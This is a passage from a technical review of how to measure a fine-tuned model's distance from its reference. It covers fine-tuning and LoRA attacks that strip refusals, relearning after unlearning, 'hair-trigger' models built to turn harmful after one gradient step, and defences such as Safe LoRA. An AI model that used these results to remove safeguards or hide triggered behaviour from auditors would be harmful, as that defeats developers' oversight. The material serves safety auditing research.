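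Changing a small fraction of a model's weights can still move it a large distance. If the changed weights are of typical size, setting 3% of the model's weights to zero moves it by about 17% of the length of its whole weight vector, since √0.03 is about 0.17. Setting 0.19% to zero moves it by about 4%. The experiments show that the choice of weights matters greatly, but not how small an L2 distance is enough to remove refusals.

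Checking that a model's safety-critical weights have not changed might help protect it. Wei and colleagues tested a version of this by freezing the most safety-relevant weights of the 7-billion-parameter model and then fine-tuning it on harmless instruction-following examples. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
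|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

When a model was trained on 100 examples, freezing two thirds of its weights did almost nothing to preserve its refusals. Wei and colleagues suggest that training creates new pathways that bypass the old safety mechanism. An auditor who measured distance only over the frozen weights would have found zero change, even though the model had mostly stopped refusing.

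*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to repair models. It ranks weights by their expected effect on safety, then trains only the top few percent on safety data and freezes the rest. This may be a good way to add safety without disturbing other abilities, but the freezing experiment is a reason to doubt that developers need to watch only those weights.

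### Is there a separate safety subspace?

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety occupies its own set of directions in weight space, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. If it did, a developer could measure or penalise movement along those directions and ignore the rest.

One study compared the weights of each base model with those of its aligned version, and took the directions in which alignment training had moved the model most as a candidate safety subspace. It also tried directions from training on safe responses alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along the candidate directions.

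Harmful training and mathematics training produced updates with the same share of their squared length in the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, harmful training should have depended on it more. The retained part had more effect than an equally large part along random directions, but it improved mathematics as well as increasing harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions along which the model is sensitive to any training. They write that constraining them controls "the magnitude of behavioral change, but not its ethical nature".

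They next removed the candidate directions from an update trained on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. Harmfulness and mathematical ability both fell. Compared with removing random directions, harmfulness fell at about the same rate, but mathematical ability fell faster. They also compared the main directions of different updates and found that those from harmful training overlapped most with those from mathematics training, not alignment training.

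The findings of Ponkshe and colleagues conflict less with those of Wei and colleagues than they seem to. Both groups found that the most influential parts of the weights serve safety and general ability together. Wei and colleagues then excluded the generally useful weights and found a small remainder whose removal hurt refusals much more than accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues studied the dominant directions without excluding the generally useful part, so they could have missed a small separate remainder. Still, a norm built from the dominant directions of alignment training would penalise useful learning about as much as harmful change.

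### How harmless training can drift into sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues ask why fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. In their idealised case, where safety loss is the forward KL on safety prompts, a small update Δ produces a safety loss of about ½ ΔᵀFΔ, with F measured on those prompts. They define the sensitive subspace as the span of F's top few eigenvectors, the directions in which a small update increases this loss the most.

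Training does not move the weights in random directions, and the gradient changes as the weights do. Random updates would be of little concern, because in a model with n weights, a random update has on average only d/n of its squared length in a sensitive subspace of d dimensions. With a billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, that is one part in ten million.

Suppose training starts exactly at right angles to the sensitive subspace. After time t, the weights have moved by approximately

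−t g + (t²/2) (∇g) g

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and ∇g describes how that gradient changes from place to place. The first term stays outside the sensitive subspace. The second can point into it, because the gradient at the new position may have a sensitive component that it lacked at the start.

An example with two weights shows the effect. Let x be the sensitive weight and y the insensitive one, both starting at zero, with F = diag(100, 0.01) as before and a fine-tuning loss of −y − xy. The gradient at the start involves only y, so a one-time check would find nothing wrong. But as y grows, it pushes x upwards. After time t, y is about t and x is about t²/2, so the safety loss is about 12.5 t⁴ + 0.005 t².

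| Training time t | Safety loss if the path stayed straight (nats) | Safety loss on the actual path (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.0008 | 0.33 |

Under the fourth-power law of Springer and colleagues, each doubling of the training time t multiplies the loss by about 16, because movement into the sensitive subspace grows as t² and the loss grows as the square of that movement. If the gradient overlaps with the subspace from the start, the movement grows as t and the loss as t², so the loss is larger early in training.

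The law applies only when a few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity, the initial gradient is nearly orthogonal to them, and the bending term has a sizeable component along them. Springer and colleagues say that under these conditions, loss of alignment is "structurally inevitable" within a small region around the original model.

The proof does not establish this. The weights have moved a distance of order t, so the quadratic formula has an error of order t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (100 times larger at t = 0.01), so the lower bound on the loss can fall below zero. Rescaling shows that the loss can be zero. Suppose only the product of two weights matters, both start at 1, and training multiplies one by eᵗ while dividing the other by eᵗ. The path bends into the sensitive direction and meets all three conditions, but the product and the model's behaviour never change.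 Only an artificial training objective would produce this path, but the theorem does not exclude it. Bending is still a plausible way for harmless training to damage safety, but the damage is not inevitable.

The experiments test parts of the theory but not the fourth-power law. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix of each module from gradients on 100 safe responses, after compressing the weights at random to 4,096 dimensions. A few eigenvalues were far larger than the rest, as the theory requires. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so the method itself produced part of this concentration.

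They then fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on seven datasets. For each fine-tuned model, they computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, on the compressed weights. A language model rated the harmfulness of the responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the results for full fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen harmfulness | Llama harmfulness |
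|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 ordinary instructions, selected for their likely harm to safety | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The overlap score was much higher for the bad advice and the harmful answers than for the benign datasets. The selected instructions made both models much more harmful, but the score did not clearly separate them from the benign data. The Qwen model trained on mathematics also appears to be a false negative, since it became nearly as harmful as the one trained on bad medical advice. With LoRA updates, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

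Even so, this score is more informative than a raw norm of the weight change. An auditor can compute it from the finished update without running the tuned model on any harmful requests. But computing the Fisher matrix requires a set of prompts and responses, so the score lacks the main advantage of plain weight distance, which needs no such data.

The theory also implies that developers who defend a model by removing the sensitive part of each update should recompute the sensitive directions as training proceeds. If they find these directions only once, before training, the path may still bend into them or the directions may shift.

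### When a small distance is the warning sign

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data, or dangerous knowledge, from a trained model. A model can appear to have forgotten even though its weights have barely changed. A little further training may then bring the knowledge back, which researchers call relearning.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied unlearning in small image classifiers, where it was practical to retrain a model from scratch without the unwanted images and use it as a standard. In one test, they unlearned a set of unusual aeroplane pictures, and accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%, close to the level of the retrained model. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models only on the images that were not meant to be unlearned. For several unlearning methods, accuracy on the unlearned pictures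 rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%.

The methods that failed in this way had moved the weights only a short L2 distance from the original model, while those that resisted relearning had generally moved them further. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried increasing this distance, by adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning or by rewarding distance from the original model during training. Both made relearning much harder, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a related technique that repeatedly blends the model's weights with random ones.

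After ordinary fine-tuning, a small weight distance is mildly reassuring, but after unlearning it suggests that the old knowledge may still be there. A penalty that keeps the weights close to the reference model would therefore work against unlearning.

In language models the pattern is weaker. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared 30 unlearned Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters. They measured how much of the forgotten text each model recovered after a relearning attack. The rank correlation between L2 distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. Without the models made with their own unlearning method, the correlation was −0.10.

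In the 3-billion-parameter model, one method moved the weights by 1.5 on average and another by 192. The attacks recovered about twice as much from the model whose weights had moved further. Random noise can also move the weights a long way and ruin the model without selectively removing the target knowledge.

Chen and colleagues propose a score based on which weights an update changes. The score is high when the update falls mainly on weights that are more active on the data to forget than on the data to keep. It had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery, and −0.74 when their own method was excluded. They explain that the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input, so training on the retained data hardly changes a weight whose input is inactive on that data, and an edit to that weight survives. This explanation is weaker when the attacker also has some of the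 forgotten data, because that data reactivates those inputs.

An attacker who trains directly on the forbidden subject is harder to stop. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) applied well-known unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned the resulting models on 1,020 questions about hazardous biology, and tested them on 255 others. None of the methods prevented relearning once the attacker tried enough learning rates. An auditor checking a claim of unlearning therefore needs to run relearning attacks at several learning rates, no matter how far unlearning moved the weights.

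## Low-rank updates and fine-tuning attacks

Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. An adapter may hold less than a thousandth as many numbers as the model. The count of trained numbers, the rank of the change and the size of the change are separate measures, and a low count or a low rank does little to limit how much the model's behaviour can change.

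### How LoRA works

Take a weight matrix W, which turns an input vector x into the output Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of W. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, alongside it. In the notation of *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the new output is

Wx + (α/r) × BAx

If W is a d × k matrix, then A is r × k and B is d × r. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them to the size of the output. The developer chooses r and the scaling constant α. The product BA has rank at most r, so the change has at most r independent directions.

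Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) explain in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that A starts with random numbers and B with zeros. The product of A and B is therefore zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the reference model. The first training step changes only B, because the gradient for A contains B as a factor. Later steps change both matrices. After training, the developer can keep A and B in a separate file or add their scaled product to W to get an ordinary model of the original size.

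A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 1, A and B have 4,096 entries each, or 8,192 in total, which is 0.05% of the matrix. At rank 8, they have 65,536 in total, or 0.4%.

### Low rank does not mean small

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. If the scaling factor is 1, the layer's output changes by b × (a·x). The L2 size of the update is the length of b times the length of a, so multiplying b by 100 makes the update 100 times as large without raising its rank. The table compares three invented updates.

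| Change to a 4096 by 4096 matrix | Trained numbers | Rank | L2 distance | Spectral distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 update, with a and b of length 1 | 8,192 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same update with b of length 100 | 8,192 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/64 added to every diagonal entry | 1 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.016 |

In the last row, training sets just one number (the amount to add), yet the change has full rank. At a given L2 distance, a low-rank update is more concentrated. The first and last updates have the same L2 distance, but the first can change the layer's output 64 times as much for the input it affects most.

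A rank-1 update can change a layer's output only along b, and it has no effect on inputs perpendicular to a. Neither property limits harm, since harmful requests may be exactly the inputs for which a·x is large. An adapter also usually changes many matrices at once, with nonlinear steps between them, so the model's responses can change in many ways.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA moved the weights further than full fine-tuning did but changed the internal activations on harmless prompts less. The LoRA updates were nearly orthogonal to the main directions of the original weights.

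### Removing refusals

Very little training can undo a model's safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The table gives the percentage of responses rated 5 before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
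|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The Llama run with 10 examples took five gradient steps.

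In the Llama runs, training could change every weight, but restricting the rank of the update would not have helped much to prevent this kind of attack. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained rank-8 adapters for two matrices in each layer of the same Llama model, which is about 4.2 million parameters, or 0.06% of the model. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 3.0% to 95.8%, compared with 95.5% for full fine-tuning. Even rank-1 updates can cause emergent misalignment, as a later section describes.

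Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while preserving its abilities. Llama 2-Chat 70B refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, and 5 afterward. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63. A developer who checked only the rank of the update and the knowledge score would have seen nothing wrong. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that an adapter of less than 100 megabytes was enough to strip the safeguards from Llama 3, whose 8-billion-parameter version takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

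These models are old, but newer ones have done no better:

- *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a deliberate attack that used only 10 harmless question-and-answer pairs. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 22% for Qwen3-4B and from 74% to 6% for Llama-3.2-3B.
- *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) edited a 320-billion-parameter model along a single direction. The original refused 92% to 100% of requests on six of seven harmful benchmarks. The edited model refused between 8% and 48% on all seven. Of 799 prompts, 546 went from a refusal to no refusal, and 2 went the other way.
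- *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) tested two methods on six models. They cut refusal rates by 74.4% and 62.3% in models tuned to follow instructions, and by 29.3% and 45.3% in reasoning models. The smaller drop is not much comfort, because the reasoning models had weaker refusals to begin with.

Larger models have been vulnerable too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reported attack success rates of 72% to 79% after harmful LoRA training of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and refusals also collapsed in a larger Qwen model. All of these newer tests required access to the weights or control of the training. A company that fine-tunes its own model for customers can inspect the data, but it would have found nothing harmful in the 10 question-and-answer pairs.

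### When the training data is harmless

The damage from fine-tuning on ordinary data varies widely between experiments. For Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Alpaca, Qi and colleagues found a harmfulness rate of 16.1%, while Hsu and colleagues found an attack success rate of 86.7%. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because Hsu and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. They also trained for five passes through the data instead of one, and at a higher learning rate.

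*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage in the setting studied, while harmless data that trained the model out of refusing did much more. This suggests that developers should check which behaviour the training changes as well as whether the data looks dangerous.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an account of what happens inside the model. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, either fully or with rank-32 LoRA. In the table, attack success is the percentage of harmful requests that received an answer another model judged unsafe.

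| Model and method | Attack success: before, after 100 examples, after 5,000 | MMLU accuracy (%): before, after 100, after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2, 75.4, 71.2 | 68.6, 55.0, 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2, 2.4, 44.8 | 68.6, 68.2, 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3, 63.6, 57.9 | 74.3, 69.7, 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3, 4.5, 9.1 | 74.3, 74.2, 71.7 |

LoRA looks much safer than full fine-tuning here, at least with few examples. But the LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so rank may not explain the whole difference. Full fine-tuning also damaged the models' general abilities. The Llama model's final MMLU score was 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

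By contrast, the earlier *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that models that handle images and text lost more safety under LoRA than under full fine-tuning on the same data. The two methods performed similarly once the researchers removed the harmful examples from that data. A low-rank update is therefore not a reliable sign that safeguards have survived.

Training examples that push the weights directly against safety make the damage worse but are not necessary for it. To test the common explanation that a few unusual examples of this kind cause the damage, Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Attack success on the Llama model still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples.

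They argue instead that the model keeps its internal representation of a harmful request, and that fine-tuning breaks the last stage, which turns this representation into a refusal. As a first piece of evidence, they decoded the activations after each layer as if they came from the final layer. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal words still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended up higher.

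The researchers next copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the position where the response begins. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. A high figure is expected here, because only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after the final layer, so its activations nearly determine the output at that position. Copying from earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it is what one would expect if the damage happens in the later layers.

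Few safety examples were needed to repair the model. Ten brought attack success back to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Starting the response with a fixed refusal phrase also helped, cutting attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version of the Llama model with a little extra safety training. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety representations survived. But in an experiment described earlier, a refusal opening also worked on a Llama base model that never had safety training. What survives may therefore be knowledge from pretraining about which requests are harmful and how refusals continue. One could test how much the safety training itself left behind by giving the same ten examples to a model that never had any.

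The evidence for this account comes from two 2024 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. If it holds for other models, comparing activations in the middle layers could show little change even in a model that has stopped refusing.

### Abilities from very small adapters

Small updates can also raise test scores. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which can shrink an adapter to a single trained number. For each weight matrix, TinyLoRA takes the two strongest directions of the original weights and combines them using fixed random matrices. Training sets only how much of each random matrix to use. Many weight matrices can share these settings, so 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes, can change every layer of a model.

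They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The 76% starting figure is doubtful because the paper elsewhere reports 88.2% for the model before this training, which would make the gain from reinforcement learning less than four points.

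The results on a wider range of mathematics tests are clearer:

| Numbers trained | Average accuracy on six tests | Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 3.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 16.0% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 16.7% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 20.0% |

Morris and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, found that training just thirteen numbers gave about two thirds of the average gain from training the whole model. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come close to their best performance. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, and the paper mentions that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

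Their explanation is that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems, and that training changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities the model already has. In its experiments, a rank-32 adapter trained on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning, for only 100 problems, matched that model's accuracy. This held for all four pairs of models.

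The smaller an update is, the more strongly its size supports this view. A 26-byte update holds 208 bits, or about 0.03 bits for each of the 7,500 training problems, which is too little to store the answers or much of a method. The rank-8 adapter that Hsu and colleagues trained takes up 8.4 megabytes at 16 bits per number, which in principle is enough to store the text of several novels. Even 26 bytes could hold a 16-byte encryption key, so a developer cannot assume that an update added no knowledge merely because it was low-rank.

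A very small count of trained numbers does give one real guarantee, about how well results carry over to new problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds* uses TinyLoRA for this purpose. In a simple version of the argument, 208 bits can describe at most 2²⁰⁸ different updates. If the 7,500 training problems are a random sample, then with 95% confidence the accuracy on new problems of the same kind is below the training accuracy by at most

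√[ (208 × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2 × 7,500) ] ≈ 0.10

With the 8.4-megabyte adapter, the same formula gives a limit of about 56, which is uninformative because the quantity cannot exceed 1. The guarantee also covers only what was measured in training. It limits how far mathematics scores can drop on new problems, but a 26-byte update could still change how the model answers harmful requests.

### What this means for measuring capability

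If a tiny update sharply raises a model's score, the earlier score was probably too low a measure of what the model could do. The password-locked models described earlier are the clearest case, and models that regain unlearned knowledge after a little training are similar.

Suppose a reference model scores 40% on a test of hacking skills and the tuned model scores 60%. To check whether the update added ability, a developer can give the reference model a little training on such tasks. If it then also scores 60%, the ability was already there and the original test understated it. If it stays near 40% despite serious effort, the update probably added ability. The tuned model needs the same extra training, since it may also have ability that the original test missed.

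Finding that an ability was already present is not reassuring, because users of the tuned model get the 60% version either way, and the old safety tests underestimated the developer's model. When the weights are public, anyone can make the small update, so the decision to release them should be based on the score after a little training.

### One gradient step

In the cases so far, a small update changed behaviour that someone could have measured beforehand by fine-tuning the model and testing the result. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a model's responses, however thoroughly, cannot reveal how an update will change it.

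The idea builds on the rescaling described earlier, which turns two weights of 1 into 100 and 0.01 without changing the output. If the network outputs w₂ × w₁ × x, a small gradient step changes the product of the weights by an amount proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 2 before the rescaling and about 10,000 after, so the same training example changes the rescaled network's behaviour 5,000 times as much.

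Bakman and colleagues extend this to matrices, which can control the direction of the change as well as its size. They prove that for any well-behaved model and almost any training data, some network gives the same outputs as the model but produces a chosen forbidden answer after one gradient step on that data. Before that step, the KL divergence between the two is zero on every prompt, so neither KL nor any test of responses can tell them apart. The number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

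They also trained real models to be fragile. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to about 500 harmful requests before and after one training step on 32 harmless examples.

| Model | Before | After a step on the Alpaca examples used to build the fragile model | After a step on other Alpaca examples | After a step on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
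| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 92.3 |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the ordinary one. In other versions of the experiment, one step made honest models give false answers, or brought back all of the information that a model had supposedly unlearned. The effect mostly disappeared when the step used mathematics problems, and the method failed when the step was ten times smaller.

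The researchers hid random sequences in a model by training LoRA adapters. The number they could hide grew roughly in proportion to the adapters' rank, which ranged from 2 to 16.

Bakman and colleagues built these models on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training commonly produces anything so extreme. One of them wrote in a blog post, *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, that it is "not likely" to happen in benign training. The result matters most to people who plan to fine-tune a model downloaded from a source they don't trust. They should test the model again after fine-tuning, even if the update is a single step. A trial update beforehand would help only if it resembles the real one, as the mathematics results show.

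### Correcting or restricting the update

Safe LoRA, the method of Hsu and colleagues, tries to remove the harmful part of an adapter after training. For each adapted matrix, it computes V, the weights of the safety-trained chat model minus those of its base model. It then replaces the update Δ with CΔ, where

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

projects onto the directions that V spans. It does so only for matrices where the projection changes the update's direction by more than a set threshold. The method needs no training data, and the table shows that it worked well in the reported tests.

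| Model and fine-tuning data | Attack success before (%) | After LoRA (%) | After Safe LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | 3.0 | 95.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 3.0 | 86.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries plus 100 harmful examples | 3.0 | 45.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 harmful examples | 7.3 | 94.9 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, summaries plus 100 harmful examples | 6.4 | 20.6 | 10.3 |

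Safe LoRA barely reduced summarisation performance. The Llama-2 model's score rose from 34% to 50.7% with LoRA and to 49.8% with Safe LoRA, which changed only about 11% of the adapted matrices. Safe LoRA had to change about 35% of them in the Llama-3 model.

The explanation has a problem, though, because the adapted matrices in Llama-2-7B are square. For a square V, the formula gives the identity matrix whenever the inverse exists, so the projection should do nothing. For the results on 100 harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues used a faster substitute, VVᵀ divided by the L2 norm of V. The size of this substitute depends on the size of V, so it is not a projection. If the entries of V were random with a typical size of 0.001, the substitute would shrink every update to less than half a percent of its original size.

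Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by shrinking the update in the matrices it changes. The results on 100 harmful examples fit this explanation. Hsu and colleagues applied the method to every adapted matrix in that test, and the Llama-2 model returned to exactly its original attack success rate and almost exactly its original score for general quality (6.34, compared with 6.31). Comparing Safe LoRA with simply deleting the update from the same matrices would show whether the directions in V matter at all. Ponkshe and colleagues found that such directions serve learning in general, which is another reason to doubt that they matter.

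*SafeMERGE* (2025) applied Safe LoRA to several Llama and Qwen models and had to tune the threshold. The results also depended on which pair of models defined V. A successor, *CSULoRA* (2026), shrinks different parts of an update by different amounts. It reduced attack success substantially while keeping most of the gains from fine-tuning, but the paper calls its safety directions "only a proxy" and offers no formal guarantee.

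Mixing safety examples into the training data is a simpler defence. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%.

Both defences work only if the person doing the fine-tuning applies them. A company can do so for every model it tunes for customers, but someone who has the weights and wants a harmful model will leave them out. Defences that developers build into a model before release are meant to protect against this. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) tested 21 open models, some with such defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It tried many training settings for each attack and found that the defences largely failed.

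## Distance between internal representations

Representation distance compares two models' internal activations on the same inputs. The result depends heavily on which differences the measure ignores.

### Activation distance and CKA

To compare two models, we run the same inputs through both and record the activations at one layer. If x_i stands for the reference model's activations on input i and y_i for the tuned model's, the L2 activation distance is

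√( Σ ‖x_i − y_i‖² )

A distance that compares two models' activations directly is zero only if the activations match exactly, so it counts any transformation as a difference. This can be too strict. If training rotates a layer's activations and the next layer's weights rotate to match, the output stays the same but the distance may be large.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) to deal with this. It compares the pattern of similarities among inputs in one model with the same pattern in the other. Put the activations into matrices X and Y, with one row per input, and subtract each column's average. The linear version is then

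CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the patterns are the same. It ignores rotations, reflections, reordering of units and uniform scaling. Because of the subtraction, it also ignores any constant added to every input's activations.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the reference model's activations on four inputs are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The table shows the value of each measure for five invented changes.

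| Change to the activations | L2 distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate every point by 90 degrees | 4.5 | 1 |
| Double every value | 3.2 | 1 |
| Add (3, 4) to every point | 10 | 1 |
| Set the second unit to zero | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| Multiply the second unit by 10 | 12.7 | 0.28 |

For the rotation, XᵀX has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rotating the points moves these numbers around in YᵀX and YᵀY but leaves the sum of squared entries in each matrix at 68, so CKA is 68/68 = 1. The L2 distance is 4.5, which is larger than the 3.2 produced by setting every activation to zero.

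Setting the second unit to zero is the most harmful change in the table, because it gives the last two inputs identical representations and no later layer can distinguish them. Yet it has the smallest L2 distance, and its CKA is 0.97. Multiplying the unit by 10 loses no information, since the next layer can divide by 10, but CKA falls to 0.28.

Constant shifts matter for safety because, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out, fine-tuning can in effect add a fixed vector to a model's activations. Researchers steer a model towards a trait in the same way. At the layer where the vector is added, CKA between the original and shifted activations would be exactly 1, however large the vector.

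A measure could go further than CKA and ignore every invertible linear transformation, including the stretch in the last row. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure gives every pair of models the same score when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs and the inputs' activations are linearly independent, for example with 4,096 units and 1,000 such prompts. CKA avoids this failure but still needs many inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a study of image models, most versions of CKA stabilised at 10,000 images, but a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000.

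Fine-tuning rarely reorders units, so plain L2 distance is a reasonable choice for comparing a tuned model with its reference model. Kaczér and colleagues tested a penalty on squared activation distance, which relies on the units keeping their order. CKA is more useful for models trained separately, whose units may be ordered differently.

### Nearly the same outputs, different representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can give nearly the same probabilities, as measured by a small KL divergence, without having similar internal representations.

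Their result covers models that score each possible label y for an input x by the dot product f(x)·g(y) and convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax. f(x) is the last layer's activations, and g(y) is a vector for the label. Language models that predict the next token are one example, with tokens as labels. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's activations into the other's.

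The proof that this fails for models that are only close builds a pair of models:

1. In the first model, every label vector has the same length ρ, and each input's activations point most nearly towards the vector of one label.
2. The second model has the same label vectors, but assigned to different labels. Each input's activations move along with its label, keeping the same length and the same angle to the label's vector.
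3. Both models therefore choose the same label for every input, but the labels that come second and third differ. For a suitable reassignment, no linear map turns one set of activations into the other.
4. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of their first choice. Their disagreements then involve only tiny probabilities, so the KL divergence goes to zero, while the activations do not move.

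In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The average correlation between the two sets of activations, after the best linear matching, never rose above 0.001.

KL divergence can be tiny even when two models differ sharply in how they rank unlikely labels. Suppose both models give a photo a 99.99% probability of being a cat, but one gives "dog" 0.009% and "truck" 0.001%, and the other reverses these two probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.00018 nats, although the models' probabilities for "dog" differ by a factor of nine, as do those for "truck", and they rank the two labels in opposite orders. An auditor who sampled labels from either model would see something other than "cat" only about once in 10,000 samples.

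Nielsen and colleagues also found rearranged activations in two image classifiers that they trained in the ordinary way. The truck cluster lay between the car and ship clusters in one model and between the car and horse clusters in the other, though the test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18). However, the KL divergence between these two models was 1.1 nats, so they are not an example of rearranged activations with near-zero KL.

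### A distance that does guarantee similarity

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues use logarithms of probabilities, so that a ninefold disagreement about rare labels counts in full. For each label, they rescale both models' log-probabilities and take the standard deviation of the difference across inputs. They do the same across labels for a chosen set of inputs. The distance is the largest of these values and two lightly weighted terms, which are included to make it a true metric.

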